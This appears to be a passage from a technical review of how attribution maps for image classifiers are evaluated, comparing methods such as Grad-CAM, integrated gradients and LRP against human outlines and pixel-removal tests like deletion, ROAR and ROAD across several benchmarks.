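A box fits an object much more loosely than a mask does. In the ImageNet-S photographs that *Does Explainability Transfer?* used, the average box covers 59% of the image and the average mask only 18%, or about 31% of the average box's area. A circle fills 79% of its box, so many of these boxes probably enclose thin objects or several separate ones.

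Human outlines also differ from each other. The online workers who annotated RIVAL10 were tested on some images with reference masks, and their attribute masks matched these with an average IoU of 0.745. On the chest X-rays, two groups of radiologists outlined the same findings. They agreed most on an enlarged heart, with an average IoU of 0.72. An IoU of 1 is therefore not a realistic target for an attribution map.

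### Boxes and masks on ImageNet-S

The August 2026 benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet-S photographs. It used boxes for the pointing game and masks for the mass fraction. A random point falls inside the box in about 60% of images, and an evenly spread map has a mass fraction of 0.18. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, the per-pixel method that did best on the masks.

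| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing game | Grad-CAM, mass fraction | VarGrad, pointing game | VarGrad, mass fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
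| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

On Swin-B, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the box in every image, but only 51% of the map's score was on the object. No method had a mass fraction above 0.60 on any network. Apart from Grad-CAM's 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2, the mass fractions in the table are well above chance, and above the roughly 0.3 that a map filling the box evenly would get.

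The coarse 7 by 7 grid accounts for only part of the score that falls outside the object. A square object of 96 by 96 pixels covers 18% of the image and can line up exactly with a block of three by three cells. If those nine cells were equally bright and all others dark, about 84% of the score would fall on the object after bilinear enlargement. Real objects fit the grid less neatly, but a mass fraction near 0.5 suggests that the maps are also bright in cells away from the object. Comparison with the masks can't show whether those cells are bright by mistake or because the classifier used the background there.

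VarGrad beat Grad-CAM on three of the eight networks and tied with it on two. Two of the wins were on the EfficientViT networks, where Grad-CAM fails for reasons specific to their attention layers. The other per-pixel methods did worse than VarGrad. On ResNet-50, for example, the plain gradient scored 0.44 and SmoothGrad 0.46. Part of VarGrad's lead over SmoothGrad may come from the squaring in its formula, as with the squared maps in CLEVR-XAI.

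The mask results don't include integrated gradients or occlusion, so they leave out the two per-pixel methods that researchers most often compare with Grad-CAM. Both appear only in the box test:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92, so the box test barely distinguishes between them. On Swin-B, integrated gradients did only slightly better than a random point.

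The ranking of attribution methods on one network poorly predicts their ranking on another. The average rank correlation between the networks' pointing-game rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. Eight networks are also few for a statistical comparison. SmoothGrad had the best average rank on the pointing game, but only the plain gradient and input times gradient were significantly worse. The data therefore can't establish whether Grad-CAM locates objects better or worse than integrated gradients across architectures.

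None of these numbers measures how well a map follows an object's border, since a map that highlights only a small patch inside the object gets a perfect mass fraction.

### Integrated gradients and occlusion on object masks

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, tested integrated gradients and occlusion against masks. They trained classifiers on eight collections, including 4,318 photographs from PASCAL VOC, CT scans of lung nodules and CT scans of pancreatic tumours. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, with IoU first and the pointing game second.

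| Method | PASCAL VOC | Lung nodules | Pancreatic tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.496 / 0.216 | 0.097 / 0.235 | 0.062 / 0.211 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.515 / 0.330 | 0.125 / 0.171 | 0.091 / 0.139 |
| Occlusion | 0.535 / 0.250 | 0.150 / 0.290 | 0.111 / 0.239 |
| RISE | 0.543 / 0.255 | 0.126 / 0.271 | 0.115 / 0.245 |

Grad-CAM has the lowest IoU in all three columns, and it also ranked last on these collections with a second network, VGG-19. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes Grad-CAM as better than the other methods on the two kinds of medical scan.

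The two scores for PASCAL VOC are also hard to reconcile. The share of a highlight that lies on the object can't be smaller than the IoU, because the highlight is never larger than the combined area of highlight and object. With an average IoU of about 0.5, a randomly chosen highlighted pixel would therefore land on the object at least about half the time, yet the brightest pixel of the Grad-CAM map did so in only 22% of images. The same discrepancy appears for all four methods, so a problem in the scoring is more likely than the brightest pixel being unusually unreliable.

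The pancreas results have another weakness, which is that scans with tumours came from one collection and normal scans from another. A classifier could tell them apart by differences between the collections without using the tumour. The test set also had only about 54 scans. Until someone repeats the comparison, *Saliency-Bench* is weak evidence for ranking integrated gradients or occlusion above Grad-CAM.

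### A test against contours

In 2016, Koh and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained without outlines could still find them. Their network had learned the PASCAL VOC classes from crops around objects. They treated the scores of several per-pixel maps as predictions of the object's contour and compared them with the contours marked in the Semantic Boundaries Dataset, counting a predicted pixel as correct if it lay close enough to a marked one.

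| Method | Trained on pixel labels | Average precision, % | Best F-score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | no | 22.5 | 31.0 |
| Deconvolution | no | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| LRP, αβ-rule with β = −1 | no | 27.3 | 34.1 |
| LRP, αβ-rule with β = 0 | no | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| LRP, ε-rule with ε = 1 | no | 31.4 | 38.0 |
| Older contour detector | yes | 19.9 | 28.0 |
| Neural contour detector | yes | 54.6 | 62.5 |

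All the attribution maps beat the older detector, even though that detector was trained on pixel labels, but the best map scored far below the neural detector. The method of combining the three colour channels also affected the scores. For the plain gradient, average precision was 22.5% when Koh and colleagues added up the channels and kept only the negative sums, and 18.8% when they took the square root of the summed squares. That difference is larger than the gap between the gradient and deconvolution.

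The ε-rule's lead may come partly from edges in the photograph. With ε = 0.01, its average precision was 31.2%, almost the same as with ε = 1. When ε is this small, the rule is close to input times gradient in a ReLU network, and multiplying by the input can copy edges into the map. However, LRP didn't highlight every strong edge. On a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog, it gave low scores to the lower right side of the body, which has a strong edge but little that is specific to the breed.

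Koh and colleagues' recolouring test measures how much the classifier relied on the contours. They slightly thickened each outline, recoloured it at random 200 times and averaged the class score. They then did the same with as many top-ranked pixels as the thickened outline contained.

| Recoloured pixels | Average class score |
|---|---|
| None | 10.20 |
| Hand-drawn outline | 7.73 |
| Highest-ranked by deconvolution | 5.68 |
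| Highest-ranked by LRP, ε = 1 | 1.73 |

Recolouring the outline lowered the class score less than a third as much as recolouring the top LRP pixels. To get a perfect contour score, a map would have to rank the outline above pixels that affect the class score more. A faithful map of this classifier should therefore get a mediocre contour score.

The test is old and covers only per-pixel methods. It leaves out Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, so it can't show whether pixel-level or region-based methods trace contours better.

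### Similar overlap, different use of the background

If outlines worked as ground truth for faithfulness, classifiers that rely more on the background should have maps that overlap less with the object. Moayeri and colleagues tested how much various networks rely on the background by adding random noise to either the object or its surroundings in RIVAL10 photographs. If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background and ā the average of the two, then

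relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so the result runs from −1 to 1. A network with 90% accuracy under background noise and 70% under object noise scores 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Higher values mean that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does.

The networks differed widely, although all of them classified more than 90% of the clean images correctly. ResNets trained to resist adversarial changes had much lower foreground sensitivity than ordinary ResNets. For photographs of ships, noise in the background often hurt classification more than noise on the ship.

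Grad-CAM maps barely reflected the differences between networks. When Moayeri and colleagues compared the maps with the object masks, the average IoU was similar across networks but varied much more between classes. The maps aren't necessarily wrong, because sensitivity to noise isn't quite the same as reliance on a region in a clean image. Still, someone who chose between these networks by the maps' overlap with the masks would have missed a large difference in how the networks use the background.

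### Why contour scores remain rare

Segmentation researchers routinely score how accurately contours are drawn. *BoundMatch* (2025), which presents a segmentation method, reports Boundary IoU and the boundary F-score. Few studies of attribution maps have adopted these measures since Koh and colleagues' test. Recent studies that use masks mostly measure overlap, or the distance between the centres of the highlight and the object.

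One obstacle to comparing heatmaps with human-drawn outlines is that a heatmap has no definite edge. *CE-FAM* (2025), which maps the concepts a classifier uses, avoids choosing a single threshold by computing the IoU over a range of thresholds and taking the area under the curve. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) sets the threshold automatically from the distribution of pixel values, but it reports each image's best IoU over all tested settings of the method's tuning parameter, and a user without a mask could not know which setting to choose.

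Another solution is to keep a fixed share of the pixels. *endoExplain* (2026), a protocol for auditing colonoscopy classifiers, keeps the top 20%. In 1,233 of 6,000 maps, several pixels tied at the cutoff, so an arbitrary rule decided which of them to keep. The protocol also scores random heatmaps and a blurred spot in the centre of the frame to show how well a map could score without using the classifier.

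Expert outlines can also be much finer than the maps. For this reason, *MultiTask Learning AI system to assist BCC diagnosis with dual explanation* (2024), a study of a common skin cancer, rejected overlap scores and instead compared the distributions of Grad-CAM values inside and outside the dermatologist's outline.

Some researchers don't want to reward a map for covering the whole object. *FAME* (2026) reports IoU but notes that not all parts of an object matter for classification. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) rejects IoU for tumour images because part of a tumour is enough to classify an image as tumorous. It instead counts a map as successful if the highest-ranked pixels overlap the tumour anywhere. *Benchmarking Class Activation Map Methods for Explainable Brain Hemorrhage Classification* (2025) uses both IoU and a similar measure, the loose hit rate.

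Any-overlap scores suit compact highlights, but scattered highlights pass far too easily. If a tumour covers 20% of an image, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten randomly placed pixels will fall on it. A per-pixel map with hundreds of scattered points would almost always pass.

A newer measure does use edges, but not human-drawn ones. The edge alignment score in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) is

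edge alignment = Σ s_i × e_i / Σ s_i

Here e_i is how sharply the photograph changes at pixel i, and s_i is how sharply the map changes there. The score is high if the map changes mainly where the photograph has strong edges, whether or not those edges belong to the object. For a bird in front of a fence, a map that traced the fence could score as well as one that traced the bird, and an edge detector would score well on every photograph.

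### Chest X-rays

Two radiologists drew reference outlines of ten findings in the CheXpert test set, and three others drew a second set. To compare attribution maps with human experts, researchers scored both the maps and the second set against the reference outlines. They tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP, occlusion and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's value with its value for a reference input.

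Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, generally located the findings best. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24% lower than the radiologists', and its highest point landed inside the reference outline 29% less often than the point the radiologists chose. The largest gap was for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76% lower. Grad-CAM's IoU was higher than the radiologists' on two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Its highest point did not land inside the outline more often than the radiologists' point on any finding.

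Accurate classification didn't guarantee accurate localization. The network detected support devices such as pacemakers and tubes with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But Grad-CAM's IoU for these devices was only 0.16, and the highest point on its map fell on them in 36% of cases.

The researchers related Grad-CAM's IoU to the size and shape of each finding. They rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so each coefficient is the predicted change in IoU as that feature goes from its lowest to its highest value.

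| Feature of the finding | Predicted change in IoU |
|---|---|
| Size | +0.57 |
| Elongation | −0.43 |
| Irregularity, the share of the tightest rectangle left empty | −0.26 |

The gap between the maps and the radiologists also grew for small, elongated and irregular findings, which is what a coarse grid would produce. The researchers enlarged Grad-CAM maps of 14 by 14 cells to fit X-rays that were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell was about 143 pixels across, far wider than a tube. They ran a separate regression for each feature, so the coefficients don't separate the effect of size from that of shape.

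Grad-CAM's lead doesn't mean that it shows finer detail than the per-pixel methods, because the researchers compared coarse versions of all these maps. The results therefore reflect the maps' general location more than their borders. To compute IoU for integrated gradients on DenseNet-121, the researchers first averaged the map over squares 100 pixels wide. Their occlusion window was 40 pixels wide and moved 40 pixels at a time, which gives only 8 by 8 positions on the network's 320-pixel input.

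The researchers also found that IoU was higher when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.29 over all findings. Some of this correlation comes from their procedure, which left the highlight empty whenever the predicted probability was below a cut-off.

*SHAMSUL* (2023) found a similar pattern when comparing maps with expert outlines on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM covered the relevant regions but extended far beyond the outlines. For lung lesions, the average IoU was zero.

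When a map overlaps poorly with a human-drawn outline, either the map or the network could be at fault. Even doctors can rely on evidence that lies outside the outline, or on something that is missing. For example, radiologists recognise air around the lung partly because normal lung texture is missing near the edge of the chest.

### Polyps

In *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (October 2026), Asare, Sagoe and Kissi fine-tuned ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 to distinguish eight classes of endoscopic image. They measured how well several kinds of map located polyps in 500 Kvasir-SEG images, after excluding images that closely resembled the training data. They tested LIME and SHAP on only 50 images because both are slow. Their version of SHAP is a per-pixel method that averages gradients between the image and several baselines. Attention rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across layers.

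| Network and method | Images | Pointing game | Mass fraction | IoU of the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 500 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM | 500 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| ViT-B/16, attention rollout | 500 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50, LIME | 50 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| ViT-B/16, LIME | 50 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, SHAP | 50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
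| ViT-B/16, SHAP | 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

An evenly spread map would have a mass fraction of about 0.15. Grad-CAM's mass fraction was more than three and a half times that, while SHAP's was less than twice that. With 50 images, the 95% confidence interval for SHAP's pointing-game score runs from 0.36 to 0.64, well below ResNet-50's Grad-CAM score. Grad-CAM's highest point was on the polyp more often for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/16, but the share of its total score on the polyp was slightly larger for ViT-B/16.

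The IoU column has to be read on a different scale, because the highlight always covers 20% of the image. Even if the highlight contained the whole polyp, its IoU could be at most 0.77 for a polyp of average size and 0.25 for one that covers 5% of the image. Like the other two scores, IoU barely measures how closely a map follows the polyp's border.

Asare and colleagues also examined a cue that lies outside any polyp outline, a small green inset in the corner of many training images that shows the position of the endoscope. The inset appears in 97% of the images of the cecum (the start of the colon) and in none of those from the upper digestive tract. A classifier can therefore narrow down the class from the inset alone.

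They blacked out the inset in 149 test images to find out which networks depended on it. They included a third network, MobileViT-S, the most accurate of the three on the full test set. For ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, they also measured how much of each map's score fell on the inset in 40 images. A ratio of 1 means the inset received as much of the score as it would in an evenly spread map.

| Network | Accuracy with inset | Accuracy without inset | Grad-CAM ratio | SHAP ratio | LIME ratio |
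|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.3% | 94.0% | 1.19 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | 93.3% | 89.3% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| MobileViT-S | 96.6% | 87.2% | not measured | not measured | not measured |

MobileViT-S clearly depended on the inset. Without it, the network lost 14 correct answers and gained none. The losses for the other two networks were not statistically significant. All three methods gave the inset more weight for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/16, although ResNet-50 lost less accuracy without it. Asare and colleagues conclude that the maps did not show which network depended on the inset.

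ResNet-50's maps could still be faithful. If the network used both the inset and the tissue, and either was enough for the right label, blacking out the inset would barely change its accuracy. A second test could cover the tissue instead and check whether the inset alone still produced the label. This would help show whether the maps are misleading or the network has two sufficient cues.

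## Tests that remove the highlighted pixels

Removal tests check a map against the classifier instead of a human-drawn outline. If a map ranks pixels by their real influence, hiding the highest-ranked ones should lower the class score quickly, and hiding the lowest-ranked ones should barely change it. These tests also work when the classifier is wrong. Their weakness is that hiding pixels changes the look of the image as well as its content, and hiding scattered pixels changes the look very differently from hiding one compact area.

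### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test replaces an image's pixels with a fill, such as black or the image's average colour, starting with the pixels the map scores highest and continuing until the whole image is replaced. It plots the probability of the class after each step and measures the area under the curve, where smaller is better. The insertion test starts from a filled or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area is better.

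If both tests use the same fill, an image with its top 20% of pixels restored is identical to one with its bottom 80% removed. Pihlgren and Främling therefore treat insertion as removal in the opposite order and subtract one area from the other:

symmetric relevance gain = area (lowest first) − area (highest first)

They chose the difference because the rankings from either curve alone can change with the fill.

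The table uses invented probabilities to show how the shape of a map can affect the curves. One map highlights a compact area on a bird, and the other highlights scattered points.

| Pixels removed | Compact, highest first | Compact, lowest first | Scattered, highest first | Scattered, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
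| 60% | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Each step is 0.2 wide, so the first area is 0.2 × (0.90/2 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.24.

The scattered map does better than the compact one on the deletion test (0.13 against 0.24, where lower is better) but worse on the insertion test (0.19 against 0.61, where higher is better). Removing a fifth of the pixels at scattered points covers the photograph in specks, a texture the classifier never saw in training, so its score collapses almost regardless of which pixels are missing. Removing a compact area deletes one part of the bird and leaves the rest looking natural. In the insertion test, a compact fifth of the image can show the bird's whole head, while a scattered fifth shows nothing recognisable. The symmetric relevance gain, which is the insertion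 area minus the deletion area, is 0.37 for the compact map and 0.06 for the scattered one. The subtraction cancels much of the damage that specks do in either order, but the result still doesn't fairly measure how well the scattered map ranks the pixels.

### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). It replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with a constant colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has seen such images in training, a drop in accuracy can no longer be due to their strange texture. The study trained five networks for each method and each share of removed pixels to average out random variation.

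This means ROAR takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods at five removal levels with three repeats, so it used small CIFAR-10 images instead of ImageNet. Grad-CAM was among the best methods there, while integrated gradients did poorly despite satisfying completeness. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found the same gap on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, the retrained network kept its original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed.

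That result doesn't prove that integrated gradients highlights the wrong places. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much of the same information, and ROAR's inventors note that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant inputs are gone. If a map highlights every other pixel in a checkerboard pattern, the test removes half the image, but each removed pixel away from the border still has four intact neighbours, which a new network can learn to use. If the map highlights a compact region of the same size instead, removing it can hide the object completely.

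The 2021 study tested the hypothesis that smoothness explained Grad-CAM's lead by smoothing the maps from its own, finer method, which then did about as well as Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. Blurring a finished map adds no information about the classifier, so an improvement from blurring alone is weak evidence that the map is more faithful.

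Unlike deletion, ROAR measures how much information about the class remains for a new network, which may use evidence that the original network ignored.

### When the hole reveals the class

Filling the removed pixels with a constant colour leaves a visible shape. If a map traces birds well, the altered training images contain bird-shaped grey patches, and the new network can learn to identify birds by the shape of the patch. Its accuracy then stays high even though every pixel of the bird is gone, and the map gets a worse score for tracing the bird accurately.

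*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) measured this leak by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. The masks contained almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. Any mask pattern that differs between classes would have this effect, not just a good outline of the object.

The study's remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), disguises the removed pixels with noisy linear imputation, which sets each one to a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that a network can then no longer tell from the image which pixels were removed, though the approach only suits data such as images, where neighbouring values are related.

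Domeniconi and colleagues use ROAD without retraining and remove pixels in both orders. They average the difference in class probability over the removal levels K = 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%:

ROAD = (1/|K|) × Σ [F(x without the lowest k) − F(x without the highest k)], for all k in K

With the numbers in the table above, the compact map would score 0.46 and the scattered map 0.075.

The new fill makes the altered images look more natural, but it puts scattered maps at another disadvantage because it can restore isolated pixels from their neighbours. If the middle pixel is removed from a row with the values 10, 12 and 14, averaging its neighbours gives 12 again, so only the noise changes the image. The fill can't restore a bird's head from the sky around it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD as well as in ROAR.

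### Average drop and maps without content

Average drop, a score from the Grad-CAM++ paper, keeps the highlighted area instead of removing it. It multiplies the photograph by the map M, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and measures the relative loss in class probability:

average drop = max(0, F(x) − F(x ⊙ M)) / F(x), averaged over images

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.72, the drop is 20%. Lower is better. (Domeniconi and colleagues print the formula with the masked image's score in the denominator, which would allow values far above 100%.)

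A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged, so its average drop is 0, a perfect score. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) demonstrated this with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except at a single pixel. Its average drop was between 0.15% and 0.38% in four sets of results. However, its deletion and insertion scores were within 3 percentage points of each other, so comparing those two scores reveals that the map is uninformative.

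*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) also measures the drop when only the areas outside the highlight remain visible, where a larger drop is better. A map of ones gets a perfect score on this too, because it leaves nothing visible.

Average drop generally favours broad maps because they leave more of the photograph visible. An integrated gradients map highlights sparse points, so multiplying the photograph by it leaves bright specks on a dark image. This puts such maps at a disadvantage even if the points are in the right places.

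The 2021 study tried to correct this by combining average drop with two other scores. Complexity is the average value of the map, so a map that highlights less of the image scores better. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map, computed for the masked photograph. The combined score, ADCC, is their harmonic mean:

ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop))

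Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, so its ADCC is close to 0. But Domeniconi and colleagues found another uninformative map, HalfCAM, that scores well. It has the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1, so it only dims the photograph and the object stays recognisable. If its average drop is 10% and those two pixels stay in the same place, its coherency is 1, its complexity is 0.5 and its ADCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11), or 0.73.

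Their own score, ARCC, replaces 1 − average drop with ROAD. HalfCAM doesn't rank pixels usefully, so removing them in either order has about the same effect. With a ROAD score of 0.02, its ARCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 50), or 0.06. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, HalfCAM, random noise and a nearly all-ones map scored low on ROAD and ARCC, but HalfCAM scored about as well as real maps on average drop and ADCC.

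On the dataset of coloured shapes, where ARCC had come first, average drop agreed least with the ground truth. It also came last on FunnyBirds, where ARCC and ROAD were about level. Because ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, the ROAD score of a Grad-CAM++ map stayed at 0.71 when the researchers raised every value to the power of 1/8, which makes faint areas much brighter. The map's ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. The drawback of this sensitivity is that ARCC favours concentrated maps, even when the classifier used a large area.

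The table gives average ARCC scores on the ImageNet photographs. Higher values are better.

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Input times gradient | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
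| Score-CAM | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Integrated gradients does better than all three class activation methods on VGG11 but worse than all three on ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. The class activation maps come from an early layer instead of the usual last one, as on the dataset of shapes. RefineCAM, which multiplies them by maps from deeper layers, raises most of their scores.

### Faithfulness correlation

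Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels instead of following the map's ranking. For each set S, it adds up the attributions a_i of the removed pixels and measures how far the class score falls. If the map is faithful, sets with a higher total should cause a larger fall:

faithfulness correlation = corr(Σ a_i for i in S, F(x) − F(x without S)), over many sets S

*Does Explainability Transfer?* used this score on its eight networks and 1,000 photographs, with 20 sets of 224 features per image. The average scores ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085. A Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each network and checks whether some rank consistently higher, gave p = 0.57, so the scores did not differ significantly among the eleven methods that work on all eight networks.

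The settings explain much of this. A set of 224 features is less than half a percent of the image, and removing so little at random rarely changes the output. Twenty sets is also a small sample. If attributions and score changes were unrelated, correlations computed from 20 pairs would have a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23. The benchmark measured a typical standard deviation of 0.234 between images, so a single image's score is almost all noise. Averaging over 1,000 images should remove most of that noise, and the larger averages may not be pure chance. But no method does consistently better than the others. Grad-CAM++ came first on four networks and scored below zero on the other four.

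To save time, the benchmark used fewer sets than the software's default of 100, so the result doesn't rule out the score in other configurations.

A related score, the faithfulness estimate, removes 448 features at a time and correlates their attributions with the change in output. It separated the methods somewhat better, with p = 0.011, or 0.055 after correction for testing five scores. On the same photographs, it often disagreed with the object masks:

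- On MaxViT-S, the plain gradient had the best faithfulness estimate, 0.307, but the lowest mass fraction. Grad-CAM had the highest mass fraction and a faithfulness estimate of −0.093.
- On PVT-v2, VarGrad had the highest mass fraction but a faithfulness estimate of −0.249, the third lowest of the eleven methods.
- On EfficientViT-B2, where integrated gradients did far better than Grad-CAM in the box test, Grad-CAM had the better faithfulness estimate, 0.114 to 0.028.

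On ResNet-50, by contrast, Grad-CAM had the best faithfulness estimate and tied with VarGrad for the highest mass fraction. The disagreements could mean that some networks rely on the background, that the removal test is unreliable, or both, and the benchmark provides no way to determine which.

### How segments and smoothing change the result

Scores can also change when only the shape of an explanation method's regions differs. Pihlgren and Främling recombined the components of RISE and similar methods, dividing the image into either a 7 by 7 grid or 49 superpixels. They also either gave every pixel in a region the same score or blended the scores of neighbouring regions near their borders. The table gives the average symmetric relevance gain in per cent.

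| Formula | Grid, one score per region | Grid, blended | Superpixels, one score per region | Superpixels, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 15.9 | 17.6 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| LIME | 14.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| SHAP | 14.5 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 18.3 |
| Average drop in score when a region is hidden | 14.9 | 16.3 | 17.1 | 17.6 |

Within any column, the best and worst formulas differ by at most 1.4 points, whereas replacing a plain grid with blended superpixels adds 2.7 to 3.8 points. A comparison of the original LIME and RISE is therefore partly a comparison of LIME's superpixels with RISE's smooth grid.

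The gain from superpixels suggests that following colour borders separates influential areas from the rest better than using a grid that ignores the photograph. In Hartley and colleagues' deletion tests, borders drawn from gradients did better than those drawn from colour. The gain from blending is harder to interpret. Blending reflects how strongly the gradual masks hid each pixel, which may make the map more accurate, but it also makes the map smoother, and smoother maps tend to score better on removal tests. Pihlgren and Främling themselves doubt whether such scores can compare maps as different as highlighted regions, heatmaps and drawings of edges.

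### Certified attribution maps

Changes too small to see can alter a photograph's map without altering its label, which makes the map a poor basis for any removal test. Anani and colleagues therefore developed a way to certify individual pixels. They add random noise to 100 copies of a photograph, compute a map for each copy and mark the top K% of its pixels. If a statistical test shows that a pixel would be in the top K% for more than 75% of noisy copies, they certify it as important. They certify unimportant pixels in the same way and leave the rest undecided.

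The certificate holds for every change to the photograph smaller than a radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the strength of the noise, τ the required share and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.10. This limits the square root of the summed squared changes over all 150,528 input values. If a change affected all values equally, each could move by less than 0.0003, so the guarantee covers only very small changes.

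The study tested 12 methods on five networks, at the input and at the final layer. It compared the share of certified pixels, localisation on mosaics of four photographs, and how far the class probability fell when certified pixels were deleted. At the input, RISE and LRP did best overall. They had the most certified pixels, and on ResNet-18 removing those pixels caused the steepest fall in class probability. Integrated gradients scored well on localisation for some networks despite having almost no certified pixels, because localisation is the share of certified pixels that fall on the right photograph.

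The deletion test on certified pixels also favours stable methods, because it removes less of the image at each step when a method has few certified pixels. The test covered nine of the methods and left out integrated gradients.

At the final layer, all methods became more stable, and all but the plain gradient and guided backpropagation located the right photograph well. On ResNet-18, these two methods produced nearly constant grid patterns that were very stable but located the right photograph no better than chance. Removing the highlighted pixels still lowered the class probability steeply. Anani and colleagues attribute this drop to the grid pattern, which disrupts the image without identifying relevant regions. This is direct evidence that a map can do well on a deletion test because of how the removed pixels are arranged.

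### Birds and pets

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, compared a new fine-grained attribution map with three class activation methods on photographs of birds and pets. To make the new map, each feature map of the last layer is sent backwards through the network to form an image. These images are then weighted by the feature maps' weights for the class and added together. A pixel's attribution is the strength of the summed image at that pixel.

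The table compares this map with the best of Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on each score. The classifier is ConvNeXt-Base.

| Score | Birds, Shu's map | Birds, best class activation method | Pets, Shu's map | Pets, best class activation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.164 | 0.409 | 0.384 | 0.571 |
| Pointing game | 0.888 | 0.705 | 0.460 | 0.409 |
| Average precision | 0.748 | 0.664 | 0.509 | 0.482 |
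| IoU | 0.319 | 0.576 | 0.428 | 0.470 |

Shu's map also led the insertion test, by 13.4 percentage points on birds and 7.1 on pets. Score-CAM had the best IoU on both, however, and Shu's map had the lowest of the four methods on birds. Shu's explanation is that the new map emphasises small, distinctive structures, while Score-CAM covers broad areas of the object. Choosing a method by IoU would therefore have meant rejecting the one whose pixels affected the classifier most.

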